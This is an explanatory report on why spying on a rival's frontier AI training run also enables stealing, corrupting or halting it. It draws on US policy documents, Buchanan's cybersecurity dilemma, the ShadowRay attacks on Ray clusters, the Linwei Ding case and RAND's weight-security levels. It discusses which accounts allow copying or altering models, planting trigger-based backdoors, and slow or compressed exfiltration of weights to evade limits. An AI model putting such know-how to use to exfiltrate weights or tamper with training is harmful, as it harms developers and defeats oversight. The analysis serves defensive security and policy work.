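# Why intelligence access to a rival's AI training run also enables theft or corruption

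## What is a training run, and what would a rival want to know about it?

A training run is the weeks or months of computation in which a developer uses data to make an AI model. The largest runs produce the most capable, or "frontier", models and can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips. Companies in the United States and China carry out most of them. Both governments treat these models as a matter of national security, so each has reason to find out what the other's developers are training. Satellite images and published papers provide some information, but the details of a run are stored on the computers that carry it out and on the developer's office network, so a state that wants them has to break into those systems. An intruder who can read the details may also be able to copy the model, alter it or stop the run. If the owner discovers the intruder, it may not be able to tell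 which of these was the aim. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict, named this predicament the cybersecurity dilemma.

### From raw text to a finished model

To train a large language model, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, a company's engineers first gather text from web pages, books, program code, licensed archives and, increasingly, the output of earlier models. They remove duplicates and junk, decide how much of each kind of text to use, and split it all into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the software handles as numbers. A large run may use tens of trillions of tokens. Frontier developers rarely publish exactly what goes into the mixture.

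Meanwhile, researchers settle the model's design and write the code that will train it. They test ideas on small models and use the results to predict how a large one will behave. Much of what is new in a frontier model is therefore in the records of these tests before the main run begins.

The main run takes place on a cluster, a large set of networked chips with attached storage. Several teams usually share a cluster, so a program called the job scheduler assigns chips to each job and starts and stops it. Chips fail often at this scale. When one does, the scheduler (or software working with it) swaps in a spare and restarts the job. The scheduler also records who requested each job, how many chips they asked for, when the job began and how often it failed.

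The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. The weights start out random. In each step of training, the chips pass a batch of text through the model, which assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then computes an error called the loss. For a single token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one in two, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss of the batch is the average over all its tokens.

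Calculus gives, for each weight, the slope of the loss: how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The software then moves every weight a little way downhill. In its simplest form the rule is

new weight = old weight − η × slope,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. A run may repeat this step hundreds of thousands of times. Nobody writes the model's abilities into it by hand; they come out of the accumulated small changes.

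Training logs record the loss at every step, along with the learning rate, the number of tokens used so far and the speed of the chips. The loss falls steeply at first, then more and more slowly. Sometimes it jumps because of bad data, a hardware fault or an unknown cause, and engineers may then go back to an earlier state and try again. To make this possible, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume training. Because it contains the weights, each checkpoint is also a usable model, even though its training is unfinished.

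Staff test some of these checkpoints with evaluations, which are sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming or finding security flaws. Once the model has learned from most of the text, the developer trains it further on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the weights according to a score. This later stage uses the same scheduler, logging and checkpoint systems. When the developer judges the model ready, it copies a final checkpoint to the servers that answer users.

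### What a rival would ask

A foreign government following such a run would want to know how large it is, how far along it is, how good the model is, what the researchers did that others have not thought of, and when anyone will be able to use the result. It would have to look for these answers in different places.

| Question | Internal system that holds the answer | What a reader would find there |
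|---|---|---|
| How much computation does the run use? | Scheduler records | Number and type of chips, hours of use, interruptions |
| How far has the run got? | Training logs | Current step, tokens used, the curve of the loss |
| How capable is the model? | Evaluation results, or a copied checkpoint | Test scores, or the model itself |
| What methods are new? | Code and its settings | Model design, data mixture, training procedure |
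| When will the developer deploy it? | Staff messages and planning documents | Target dates, delays, disputes over readiness |

The amount of computation is the easiest of these to work out. It equals the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. With invented but realistic figures, 50,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second, 40 per cent efficiency and 90 days give about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. A reader can also estimate it from the code and the logs, using a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. By that rule, a model of 500 billion weights trained on 50 trillion tokens needs about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. In designs that use only part of the model for each token, only that part counts. A reader with both kinds of record could check one estimate against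 the other.

It is a little harder to tell how far along the run is, since a log showing step 200,000 is of limited use without the planned total. The settings file normally has that total. The learning rate in the log is also a hint, because developers commonly lower it towards the end of a run.

The records of a training run are least useful for judging what the model can do. The loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a rival can't tell from it whether the model can break into a hardened network. Evaluation scores are more informative, but the developer chose the tests. A defence ministry may care about something the developer never measured, such as how well the model finds flaws in the ministry's own software, and the only way to find out with confidence is to test the model. To do that before release, an outsider needs a checkpoint or a way to run one inside the developer's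 systems, so finding out what the model can do is nearly the same act as taking it.

The deployment date, by contrast, may not be in any technical record, because it depends on decisions that managers have yet to make. The code contains the method, but often only the researchers' notes and messages record why they adopted it and what they tried without success. A state that wanted all the information in the table would therefore probably need access to both the cluster and the ordinary office systems around it, or to the user account of an employee who can reach both.

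A rival can learn some of this from outside once the model is on sale. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* describes companies sending requests through cloud platforms and grey-market resellers to hide where the requests came from. Because distillation relies on a model that answers outside customers, it gives no view of a model still in training, which is the one a government worried about surprise would most like to see.

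### Foreign AI projects as intelligence targets

The American government has said in writing that it wants this knowledge. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommends prioritising, collecting and distributing "intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". It gives the job to the intelligence agencies together with the Department of Energy, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. The Center's inclusion suggests that the planners wanted technical assessments as well as news of budgets and personnel.

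Less than a year later, President Trump turned the recommendation into an order. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" across the "AI technology stack", with attention to threats to American security and competitiveness. The memorandum defines that stack to include chips, servers, storage and networks, the pipelines that prepare data, the models themselves, and the "security and cybersecurity measures for AI models and systems". Read literally, the order covers how foreign developers protect their models as well as what the models can do. Information about those protections helps in judging whether a third party might steal a model, and it is also what an intruder would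 want first.

Neither document mentions training runs or specifies how the agencies should collect intelligence. Recruiting employees, intercepting messages and reading Chinese publications would all satisfy the wording. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so its public text is not the whole policy. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported in October that the official responsible, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, was also taking over the White House's AI portfolio.

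Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, has been more direct about who the targets are. In May 2025 he said the agency's top priority was China, and in particular helping American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in AI, chips and other fields, according to Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025). He went further at a conference in Washington on 8 September 2026, where he argued that much of the information that matters is now in the private sector, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. He called Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets, according to a New York Times report relayed in Digi24's *China, desemnată oficial țintă pentru spionajul american. Anunțul adjunctului CIA*. Earlier administrations had generally tried to separate spying for national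 defence from spying for economic gain. In 2015 Washington and Beijing agreed to refrain from economic espionage, but the United States later accused China of breaking the agreement.

Within days, on 11 September, China's Ministry of Commerce expressed "grave concerns", demanded that the spying stop and threatened punishment under China's Counter-Espionage Law, as reported in Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). The ministry's full answer in Chinese, in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美国中情局高官公开表示对中国开展间谍活动答记者问* (2026), adds that an American presidential directive of 2014 and an executive order of 2022 both forbid intelligence agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. The ministry was responding to a speech and did not claim to have found anyone inside a Chinese developer's systems. But a Chinese company that does find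 an intruder will now interpret the discovery in light of what Ellis said.

Evidence of Chinese interest in American runs comes mostly from the American side, which has its own reasons to emphasise it. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, had earlier claimed that models in American data centres could be "stolen or surveilled". *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo) describes two incidents that the firm's researchers heard about from officials and data centre operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a large company's AI data centre. In the other, an attack on a single component failed, but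 would otherwise have shut a similar site for months. The article names neither the companies nor the attackers, so outsiders cannot check these accounts. A former OpenAI employee had also criticised the company's security to the researchers, and OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

### Theft, corruption and disruption

The standard way to classify information security threats is by which of three properties they violate. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody has tampered with data or systems, and availability means that systems work when their owners need them. The White House memorandum defines AI security in these terms. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden tampering with models, gives an example of violating each: stealing a model's weights, planting a hidden behaviour in a model, and knocking a data centre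 offline.

Theft is copying weights, training data or code without permission. It breaches confidentiality, as does reading a training log. But a rival that reads the log only learns about the model, while one that steals the weights has the model itself, and one that steals both the data and the code may be able to train its own.

Corruption, an unauthorised change to the data, the code or the weights, is a failure of integrity. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish changes that merely make a model worse from those that make it serve the attacker, for example by writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. They consider the first kind relatively easy to detect, because falling performance shows up in ordinary testing. They also think integrity gets too little attention compared with confidentiality or availability, because outages cost a company money at once and theft of weights is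 at least a recognised problem.

Disruption means stopping, slowing or damaging the run or its hardware, which causes a loss of availability. An attacker can do this by physical force, without getting into the computer systems. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) opens with a case from March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. The word "sabotage" usually covers both deliberate disruption and deliberate corruption.

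Spying that only gathers information does not fit neatly into this scheme. Brookings lists theft, sabotage, and "covert access that enables surveillance or manipulation of AI systems" as the ways an adversary might compromise a frontier data centre. The last item groups watching a system with tampering with it because the same access can be used for both.

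## Why does access gained for spying also allow attack?

Security specialists had worked out why access for spying also allows tampering long before anyone worried about AI training runs. In 2009 the US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science and technology, published a study of cyberattack as a policy tool. Its chapter *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* compares two things a state might do inside an adversary's network. A cyberattack alters, disrupts or destroys the systems or the information in them. Cyberexploitation, the committee's term for spying, takes information while leaving everything in working order.

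The committee found that both spying and attack require a vulnerability (a weakness in the target), access (a way to reach that weakness) and a payload (the action the intruder takes once inside). It used a locked filing cabinet as an illustration. The vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick. Access is a route to the cabinet, which is much harder to get if the cabinet is on the International Space Station than if it is in a Washington office. The payload is what the intruder does after opening the drawer: a spy copies the papers, while an attacker burns or alters them. Both must first reach the cabinet and open the lock, and the committee concluded that the payload is the only technical difference between spying and attack.

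Spies have to be quieter than attackers. A spy wants to keep collecting information from one break-in, and a target that notices will change its plans or shut the intruder out. An attacker often has less need of secrecy, since the damage will give the attack away. So a spy has good reason to build hidden, lasting access that someone could later use to launch an attack.

A single piece of software can also both spy and attack. The committee imagined a payload that sends back information early in a conflict and then, on command, degrades the network it has been monitoring. It thought that adding the attack function would cost so little that officials might order it routinely. The committee had no specific knowledge of American capabilities, so this is a judgement about incentives. But it cited a 2005 Air Force doctrine document that describes "dual-purpose" units, which gather intelligence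 in peacetime and in doing so practise the skills they would need for an attack.

### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

The committee's analysis explains why one intrusion can serve both spying and attack. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) examines what this does to relations between states that distrust each other. The book starts from the security dilemma, an idea that the political scientists John Herz and Robert Jervis developed during the Cold War. A state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot be sure that protection is the purpose, and they arm in response. Everyone ends up less safe, even if nobody wanted a war. Buchanan argues in three steps that the same thing happens with hacking.

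Buchanan argues that a state that wants the option of a serious cyberattack has to break in well before it needs to use it. Unlike a missile, which engineers can design and test at home, attack software has to fit the target's particular machines, and much of what its designers need to know is available only from inside the target's network. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017), a review of Buchanan's book, recounts his example of Nitro Zeus, an American contingency plan from the early Obama years. While the United States negotiated with Iran over its nuclear programme, American hackers penetrated Iran's financial, transport and air defence systems to prepare weapons for use if diplomacy failed.

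*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) lists attacks that followed months or years of reconnaissance. One was Stuxnet, the malicious software that interfered with Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its designers drew on earlier spying against Iranian targets and fitted the code so closely to Iran's equipment that it would have been useless against North Korea's. Iranian hackers likewise spent months inside the networks of the Sands casino company and the oil producer Saudi Aramco before attacking them. Denial-of-service attacks need no such preparation. They try to knock a service offline from outside, for instance by flooding it with traffic. Iran used them against American banks in 2012, but Buchanan and Cunningham judged that they did little harm.

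Intrusion is also useful for defence. Buchanan gives an example from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The US National Security Agency's network defenders were struggling with break-ins by a Chinese hacking group that the agency called BYZANTINE CANDOR, so they asked the agency's own hackers for help. The agency's hackers got into five of the computers from which the group worked and found the source code of its new tools, along with biographies of White House officials and others it planned to target. The defenders could then prepare for intrusions before they happened. Buchanan thinks other countries probably depend on such break-ins even more, because the United States can watch a great deal of internet traffic through its telecommunications companies and most governments can't.

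A state that finds an intruder can't tell what the motive is, and it knows that information gathered for defence would also help an attacker, so it has to treat the intrusion as a threat. Kello notes that in an ordinary arms race, governments could at least count each other's weapons, even if they doubted each other's intentions. Here they are often unsure of both. Each side's precautions frighten the other and give it one more reason to spy.

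A frontier training run fits this pattern closely. Suppose an American agency breaks into a Chinese developer's cluster because officials in Washington fear being surprised by a model that is good at hacking. The officials would probably call this defensive. The Chinese engineers who found the intruder would see someone who could spoil months of work, and they would have no good way to learn what the officials intended.

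Reviewing Buchanan's argument in Nye, Kollars and colleagues' *Roundtable 10-6* (2018), the political scientist Jon Lindsay found the accounts of offence and defence persuasive but doubted that intrusions lead to escalation, which depends on how defenders behave. He noted that the problem also exists outside computing, since a human agent can be a spy one day and a saboteur the next. He added that a failed attack exposes the intruder's methods and so ends the spying too. A state with a live view of a rival's training run would therefore lose valuable intelligence if it tried to wreck the run and failed. That risk is a reason for restraint, but it doesn't remove the state's ability to do harm.

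Another reviewer, Rebecca Slayton, thought Buchanan made it sound too easy for intruders to lie in wait. The longer they stay, the more likely someone is to find them, and the target may lock them out by accident when it changes its systems. This objection seems especially strong for AI clusters, where engineers change the software often and add hardware as fast as they can buy it.

Spies can also do damage by accident. In an interview for Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar*, Buchanan mentioned Snowden's claim that Syria lost its internet connection in 2012 because of a mistake during a spying operation. Buchanan said it was hard to know whether the details were true. Still, a training run would be easy to break this way. Thousands of chips work in step, so badly written spyware that slowed or crashed a few of them could hold up all the rest.

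### What a spy needs in order to stay

Stealing one document may take a few minutes, but following a training run takes weeks or months, because the logs grow every day and the most informative test results come late. The spy therefore needs a foothold (an unauthorised ability to operate inside the developer's systems) that survives machine restarts and password changes.

Intruders usually keep their access by installing an implant, software that stays on the victim's machines and takes instructions from outside. To install one, they must be able to run their own code on those machines. They often also want an administrator's credentials, because an administrator can open other people's files, create accounts and change what the monitoring software records.

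These powers can be used for either spying or attack. When someone starts a program, the operating system checks whether that person's account has permission to run it and to open the files it uses, but doesn't check the person's purpose. An account that can both read and change last night's training log can therefore run a program that reads it or one that erases it. The implant's operators can also repurpose it by sending it a new payload months after the break-in, over the connection they already use to collect information, without having to defeat the victim's defences again.

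Buchanan and Cunningham stress that a victim might notice little as an operation that began as pure espionage moves quickly to gathering what an attacker needs. The hackers could also use the same access to wipe important files. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence of such a shift from spying to attack in Ukraine, where hackers cut off electricity in 2015 after what may have begun as ordinary spying. A technical review of that attack concluded that the hackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance of the power companies' networks, more than their tools or expertise. Sabotage still takes work beyond gaining access.

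The harm an intruder can do depends on the permissions they gain. Most systems have separate permissions for reading a file, changing it and running a program, and a careful administrator gives each account only those it needs. An intruder who takes over an account gets its permissions.

### Levels of access in a training cluster

The table below shows what each of six kinds of access would normally let someone do. Arrangements vary between companies, and a developer could restrict any of these kinds of access further. The last row covers management controllers. Each server has one, a small separate computer that technicians use to monitor, restart and reprogram the server remotely.

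| Kind of access | Observe the run? | Copy the model or data? | Alter the model or data? | Halt the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard viewer | Yes: progress, loss, use of chips | No, only charts and figures | No | No |
| Engineer's account | Yes, for the team's own runs | Usually | Usually, through code, settings or data | Yes, for the team's own jobs |
| Scheduler administrator | Yes: every job on the cluster, though not always the loss | Often, because the role can start jobs that open other users' files | Often, for the same reason | Yes, any job |
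| Read access to storage | Yes, from saved logs and checkpoints | Yes | No | No |
| Write access to storage | Only if the account can also read | Only if the account can also read | Yes: data, code and checkpoints | Yes, by removing files the run needs |
| Control of management controllers | Barely: power, temperature, faults | Not directly, but possible once the server's basic software has changed | Not directly, with the same exception | Yes, by switching servers off |

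Some of these positions are poor ones for a spy. Someone with access to the management controllers can switch off a large part of the cluster but learns almost nothing about the model from temperature and power readings. A scheduler administrator can see that a job is using 50,000 chips but may not see whether the training is going well. A spy with an engineer's account can learn most of what a rival would want to know, and can also copy the model and alter or halt the training.

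### One stolen engineer's account

Suppose an engineer is on the team that keeps a 90-day training run going. She checks the loss every morning and changes the settings when it jumps. After a fault, she restarts the run from an earlier checkpoint, and every few days she copies a checkpoint to the machines where her colleagues test it. Her account has to permit all of this so that she can do her job without constantly asking other people for help.

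On day 30, a foreign intelligence service obtains the engineer's login. It wants only to find out how far the run has got and when it will finish. An officer signs in as the engineer and reads in the log that training has reached step 200,000, and in the settings file that 600,000 steps are planned. The officer can now report to headquarters that, at this pace, the run will finish on schedule.

An intelligence officer who uses an engineer's stolen login to spy on a training run can also copy the checkpoints, because the engineer needs access to them to restart the run. The engineer can edit the training code and choose which data files it reads, so the officer can make a change that affects every later training step. The officer can also stop the run, because the engineer can cancel a job that has gone wrong. These powers come with the account, so an intelligence service cannot steal it for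 spying without gaining them too.

A well-run company would limit some of what a spy could do with a stolen login. It might require a second engineer to approve any change to the code, or store finished checkpoints where only a handful of people can open them. A limit on how much data can leave the network would make copying a large model slower and easier to notice. The ability to halt a run is probably the hardest to restrict, since whoever is on duty must be able to stop a failing run quickly. The danger of a stolen login therefore depends on the safeguards the developer chose before the theft, not on the spy's intentions.

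### The attacks on Ray clusters

Criminals have already exploited access to AI computing systems. Ray is open-source software that divides AI work among many machines and runs it as jobs. Its developer, Anyscale, counts Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Ray has a dashboard for tracking jobs, and by default it didn't check the identity of anyone who used the dashboard's connection to submit new ones. Anyscale considered this a design choice because it expected customers to run Ray only inside a protected network, but many left it open to the internet.

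Oligo Security's *ShadowRay Attack AI Workloads Actively Exploited in the Wild* gave the first account of the consequences in March 2024. Oligo, an Israeli company that sells protection against such intrusions, named the campaign ShadowRay. It reported that intruders had compromised thousands of exposed Ray servers around the world, some for at least seven months, and estimated that the machines the intruders might have taken over were worth almost a billion dollars. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking campaigns, dates the activity from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals among the sectors hit. The entry cites only one source, so it adds little independent confirmation.

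Most of the intruders wanted computing power, which they used to generate cryptocurrency. They also took scrambled copies of passwords and set up connections that let them keep sending the machines commands. Oligo's researchers found much more within the intruders' reach, including production databases, keys to other machines, and credentials that would have let someone replace a company's models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The researchers warned that an attacker in this position could steal models or corrupt them during training, but didn't report seeing anyone do either.

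The second wave was larger. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), also for Oligo, reported in November 2025 that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. That count covers exposed servers whether or not they had been compromised, and it includes some decoys that security researchers had set up to study attackers. But the intruders, a different group this time, had taken over some very large systems, including a cluster of more than a thousand machines. On one server they had access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets.

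They did much of what the table lists. They could see the jobs running on the machines, and they copied the credentials of at least one database. They killed rival groups' mining programs and often the owners' legitimate jobs. They used some of the machines to attack websites and to search for other exposed clusters. They also limited their own use of the processors to about 60 per cent, apparently to avoid being noticed, as a spy would. The infected machines checked for new instructions every fifteen minutes, so the group could change what its software did on all of them without breaking in again. When the service that hosted this software closed the group's account, the group moved to another one within days.

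The researchers again described the theft of models as possible but did not report seeing it. The case is good evidence that one foothold can give an intruder several powers, since the intruders used the same access to watch, copy and halt. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers, who presumably don't leave their training clusters open to the internet, and it doesn't show how hard it would be for a state to get into one. Kello and Nina Kollars both complained in reviews of Buchanan's book that it concentrates almost entirely on states. The case supports that complaint, because a developer that finds an intruder in its cluster may be dealing with a foreign government or with someone mining cryptocurrency. Anyscale has since added an identity check to Ray and plans to switch it on by default in a future release, according to GitLab's database of software flaws.

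### An account that can only read

The National Research Council's comparison assumes an intruder who can run either kind of payload, for spying or for attack. Access gained for spying does not always allow attack, because some access is read-only. A person with a viewer's login to a dashboard that accepts no commands could watch the loss fall for 90 days but could not change any of the numbers. Anyone hoping to design monitoring that both governments could tolerate would probably begin with a read-only account like this one.

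The owner can cut off a spy's read-only account at any time, for instance by changing a password, so a state that badly wanted to follow a training run to the end would be unwise to rely on one. The usual remedy is to install an implant, which requires permission to do more than read.

Read access can also help an intruder prepare an attack. The National Research Council's committee described an observer who only watches a network's traffic to work out which machines matter most. This doesn't disrupt the network, but it shows the observer where to aim a later attack. On the Ray machines, Oligo's researchers found passwords and access keys in settings and records of past commands, so an intruder who can only read files may find the password of someone who can change them.

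What an intruder can do also depends on what the account can read. A dashboard account shows a set of charts, but an account that can read the storage system where a run saves its checkpoints gives access to the model's weights. The intruder can then copy the model without altering anything in the cluster.

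## How does watching a run allow theft of the model?

A spy who reads the training code learns the method immediately. To steal the model as well, the spy has to copy its weights out of the developer's network, and a large model's weights take up terabytes. A developer that is good at blocking large transfers can still lose its methods to anyone who can read the code.

### Stealing a method by reading it

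*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study published in July by the American research organisation RAND, examines how rivals could acquire a developer's "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some are very small. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that the attention mechanism, the idea behind almost every current language model, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Others are large, such as a complete training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, but 50,000 lines of 40 characters each take up only 2 megabytes, about the size of a phone photo.

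The study lists 44 attack vectors, or ways for an outsider to get such knowledge. Of these, 38 come from RAND (2024), an earlier study of how to protect model weights. Five of the six new ones involve watching or listening to people: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out in conversation, and learning them from former employees. The sixth is planting data that makes a model leak secrets later. A camera pointed at a whiteboard could capture a new training method in one afternoon, though it would be an impractical way to steal a trillion weights.

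Methods are also harder to protect than weights, because a developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while its methods are spread across code, notebooks, chat messages and its researchers' memories. Someone who can see only a dashboard learns much less, though a loss curve that falls faster than their own would suggest that a better method exists.

A rival that is short of chips and a year behind in its training methods would gain a lot by stealing better ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold saving each year. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned of it before publication would have had no new model to run, but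 it could have improved every model it trained afterwards. For this reason, they rate some insights as more valuable, in some respects, than any single model.

That depends on the thief having the chips, data and engineers to use the method, and on nobody else discovering it first. The study doesn't estimate the value of particular thefts. It relies heavily on the judgement of 20 experts, most of them in security. Only one is listed as an expert in AI research, so their judgement is probably more reliable on how secrets leak than on how much those secrets are worth.

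RAND's main remedy is to divide up the knowledge. It describes five levels of protection for methods, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At the third, a researcher who wants to know about another team's training method might receive only a written summary, over a channel that security staff monitor. At the fifth, the teams work in separate shielded buildings and nobody belongs to more than one team. RAND also lists on-site living quarters among the measures.

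These divisions would help less against an intruder who takes over the account of an engineer on the main run. The engineer launches code that combines the work of several teams, so the account probably needs read access to most of it.

### The files that Linwei Ding took

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, involved this sort of knowledge. Google hired him in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about its AI data centres. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded files about them to his personal Google Cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's specialised AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom networking card, the software through which chips communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of them as a single supercomputer. The trade secrets concerned the machinery for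 training models and did not include any model's weights.

Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. At the trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of text would take up about 6 megabytes, and diagrams would add to that.

While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese technology company, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

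A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He ruled that the evidence could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that China's government would benefit. The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and then two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives it as $25,000.

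Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Ding was an employee, so he didn't have to break into anything, but an intruder with his login could presumably have read the same files. He spread the copying over about a year and sent the files to Google's own cloud service, where a few megabytes would hardly have stood out. Prosecutors knew who had taken the files and where he hoped to use them, but they could not prove that he meant to help a government.

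### How long it takes to copy the weights

The size of the weights gives a developer some protection. Many developers store each weight in two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. The time needed to send a file is

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second,

because a byte contains eight bits. At 100 megabits per second, a speed that many homes have, 2 terabytes take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. At 1 megabit per second they take about 185 days.

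A training log is tiny compared with the model. If a run has a million steps and the log records 16 bytes for each, enough for the step number and the loss, the whole log is 16 megabytes, or 1/125,000 the size of the model. A spy who sent it out gradually over a 90-day run would need to send about 16 bits per second on average.

The table gives transfer times for several things an intruder might take. Its last column uses a limit of 400 kilobytes per hour, RAND's 2024 example of how tightly a developer might restrict data leaving a server that holds weights.

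| What leaves the network | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 400 kilobytes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code, 50,000 lines | 2 MB | Under a second | 16 seconds | 5 hours |
| Training log, a million steps | 16 MB | 1.3 seconds | 2 minutes | 40 hours |
| Full model | 2 TB | 44 hours | 185 days | 570 years |
| Model compressed to 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 11 hours | 46 days | 143 years |
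| A quarter of the compressed model | 125 GB | 3 hours | 12 days | 36 years |

Suppose a developer finds that an intruder spent a month in its cluster, and reliable records show that only 10 gigabytes left the network in that time. The intruder cannot have sent the full model out over that network. But 10 gigabytes is enough for the log, the code and years of staff messages, so the records don't rule out spying. They don't rule out tampering either, since an intruder who wants to alter a run may need to send only a small file in and almost nothing out.

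A thief can weaken even that evidence by compressing the weights or taking only some of them. RAND noted in 2024 that models still perform fairly well when each weight has only four bits, which cuts the model in the example to 500 gigabytes. Many large models also consist of "experts", sections that handle different inputs, and RAND warned that as little as a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous abilities. It advised developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its stored size, and preferably even smaller.

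In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a compressed version of one of its models had leaked online. Its chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer.

A thief could also copy the model slowly. An outgoing stream of 1 megabit per second would be easy to miss among the normal traffic of a large data centre, and an alarm that sounds only when the speed jumps might never go off. The developer therefore has to add up everything that left during the time the intruder might have been inside. Over a year, 10 gigabytes a month comes to 120 gigabytes, nearly enough for the smallest copy of the model in the table. But copying slowly means the thief has to stay hidden for longer.

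All of this assumes that the intruder hasn't altered the traffic records. RAND recommends using hardware to protect monitoring logs against the strongest attackers.

### Limits on outgoing data

RAND based its 2024 study on interviews with about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It grouped the 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories, from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It also described five classes of attacker and a level of protection to match each. The table shows each class's resources and a few of the measures RAND thought necessary against it.

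| Level | Attacker | Some of the protections for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Access records, extra checks at login |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee | A few central copies, and software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
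| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | 1,000 leading experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's full resources | Storage on a network with no outside connection |

A government determined to follow a rival's frontier run would belong in one of the last two rows. RAND estimated that the most capable states could each mount more than 100 operations of the fourth row's kind a year. It didn't think any developer could achieve the fifth level of protection in 2024, and expected that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The specialists agreed on what the two lowest levels required but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought the third level was enough against anyone, while others believed nothing would seriously slow a top-priority operation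 by a leading state.

The scheme has influenced companies' policies. Google DeepMind, for example, uses RAND's levels in its safety framework to state how well it should protect models with particular dangerous abilities.

Limits on outgoing data rely on the weights being large. RAND suggested that a server might release less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a 2-terabyte model that is 20 gigabytes a year, and a limit of 400 kilobytes per hour would allow only about 3.5 gigabytes. Alternatively, each approved researcher could be allowed to take out one gigabyte a month, with no more than 50 such accounts. A thief with one account would need 167 years to remove the full model, but one who controlled all 50 could remove the 500-gigabyte version in ten months, so the limit on the number of accounts is as important as the monthly allowance.

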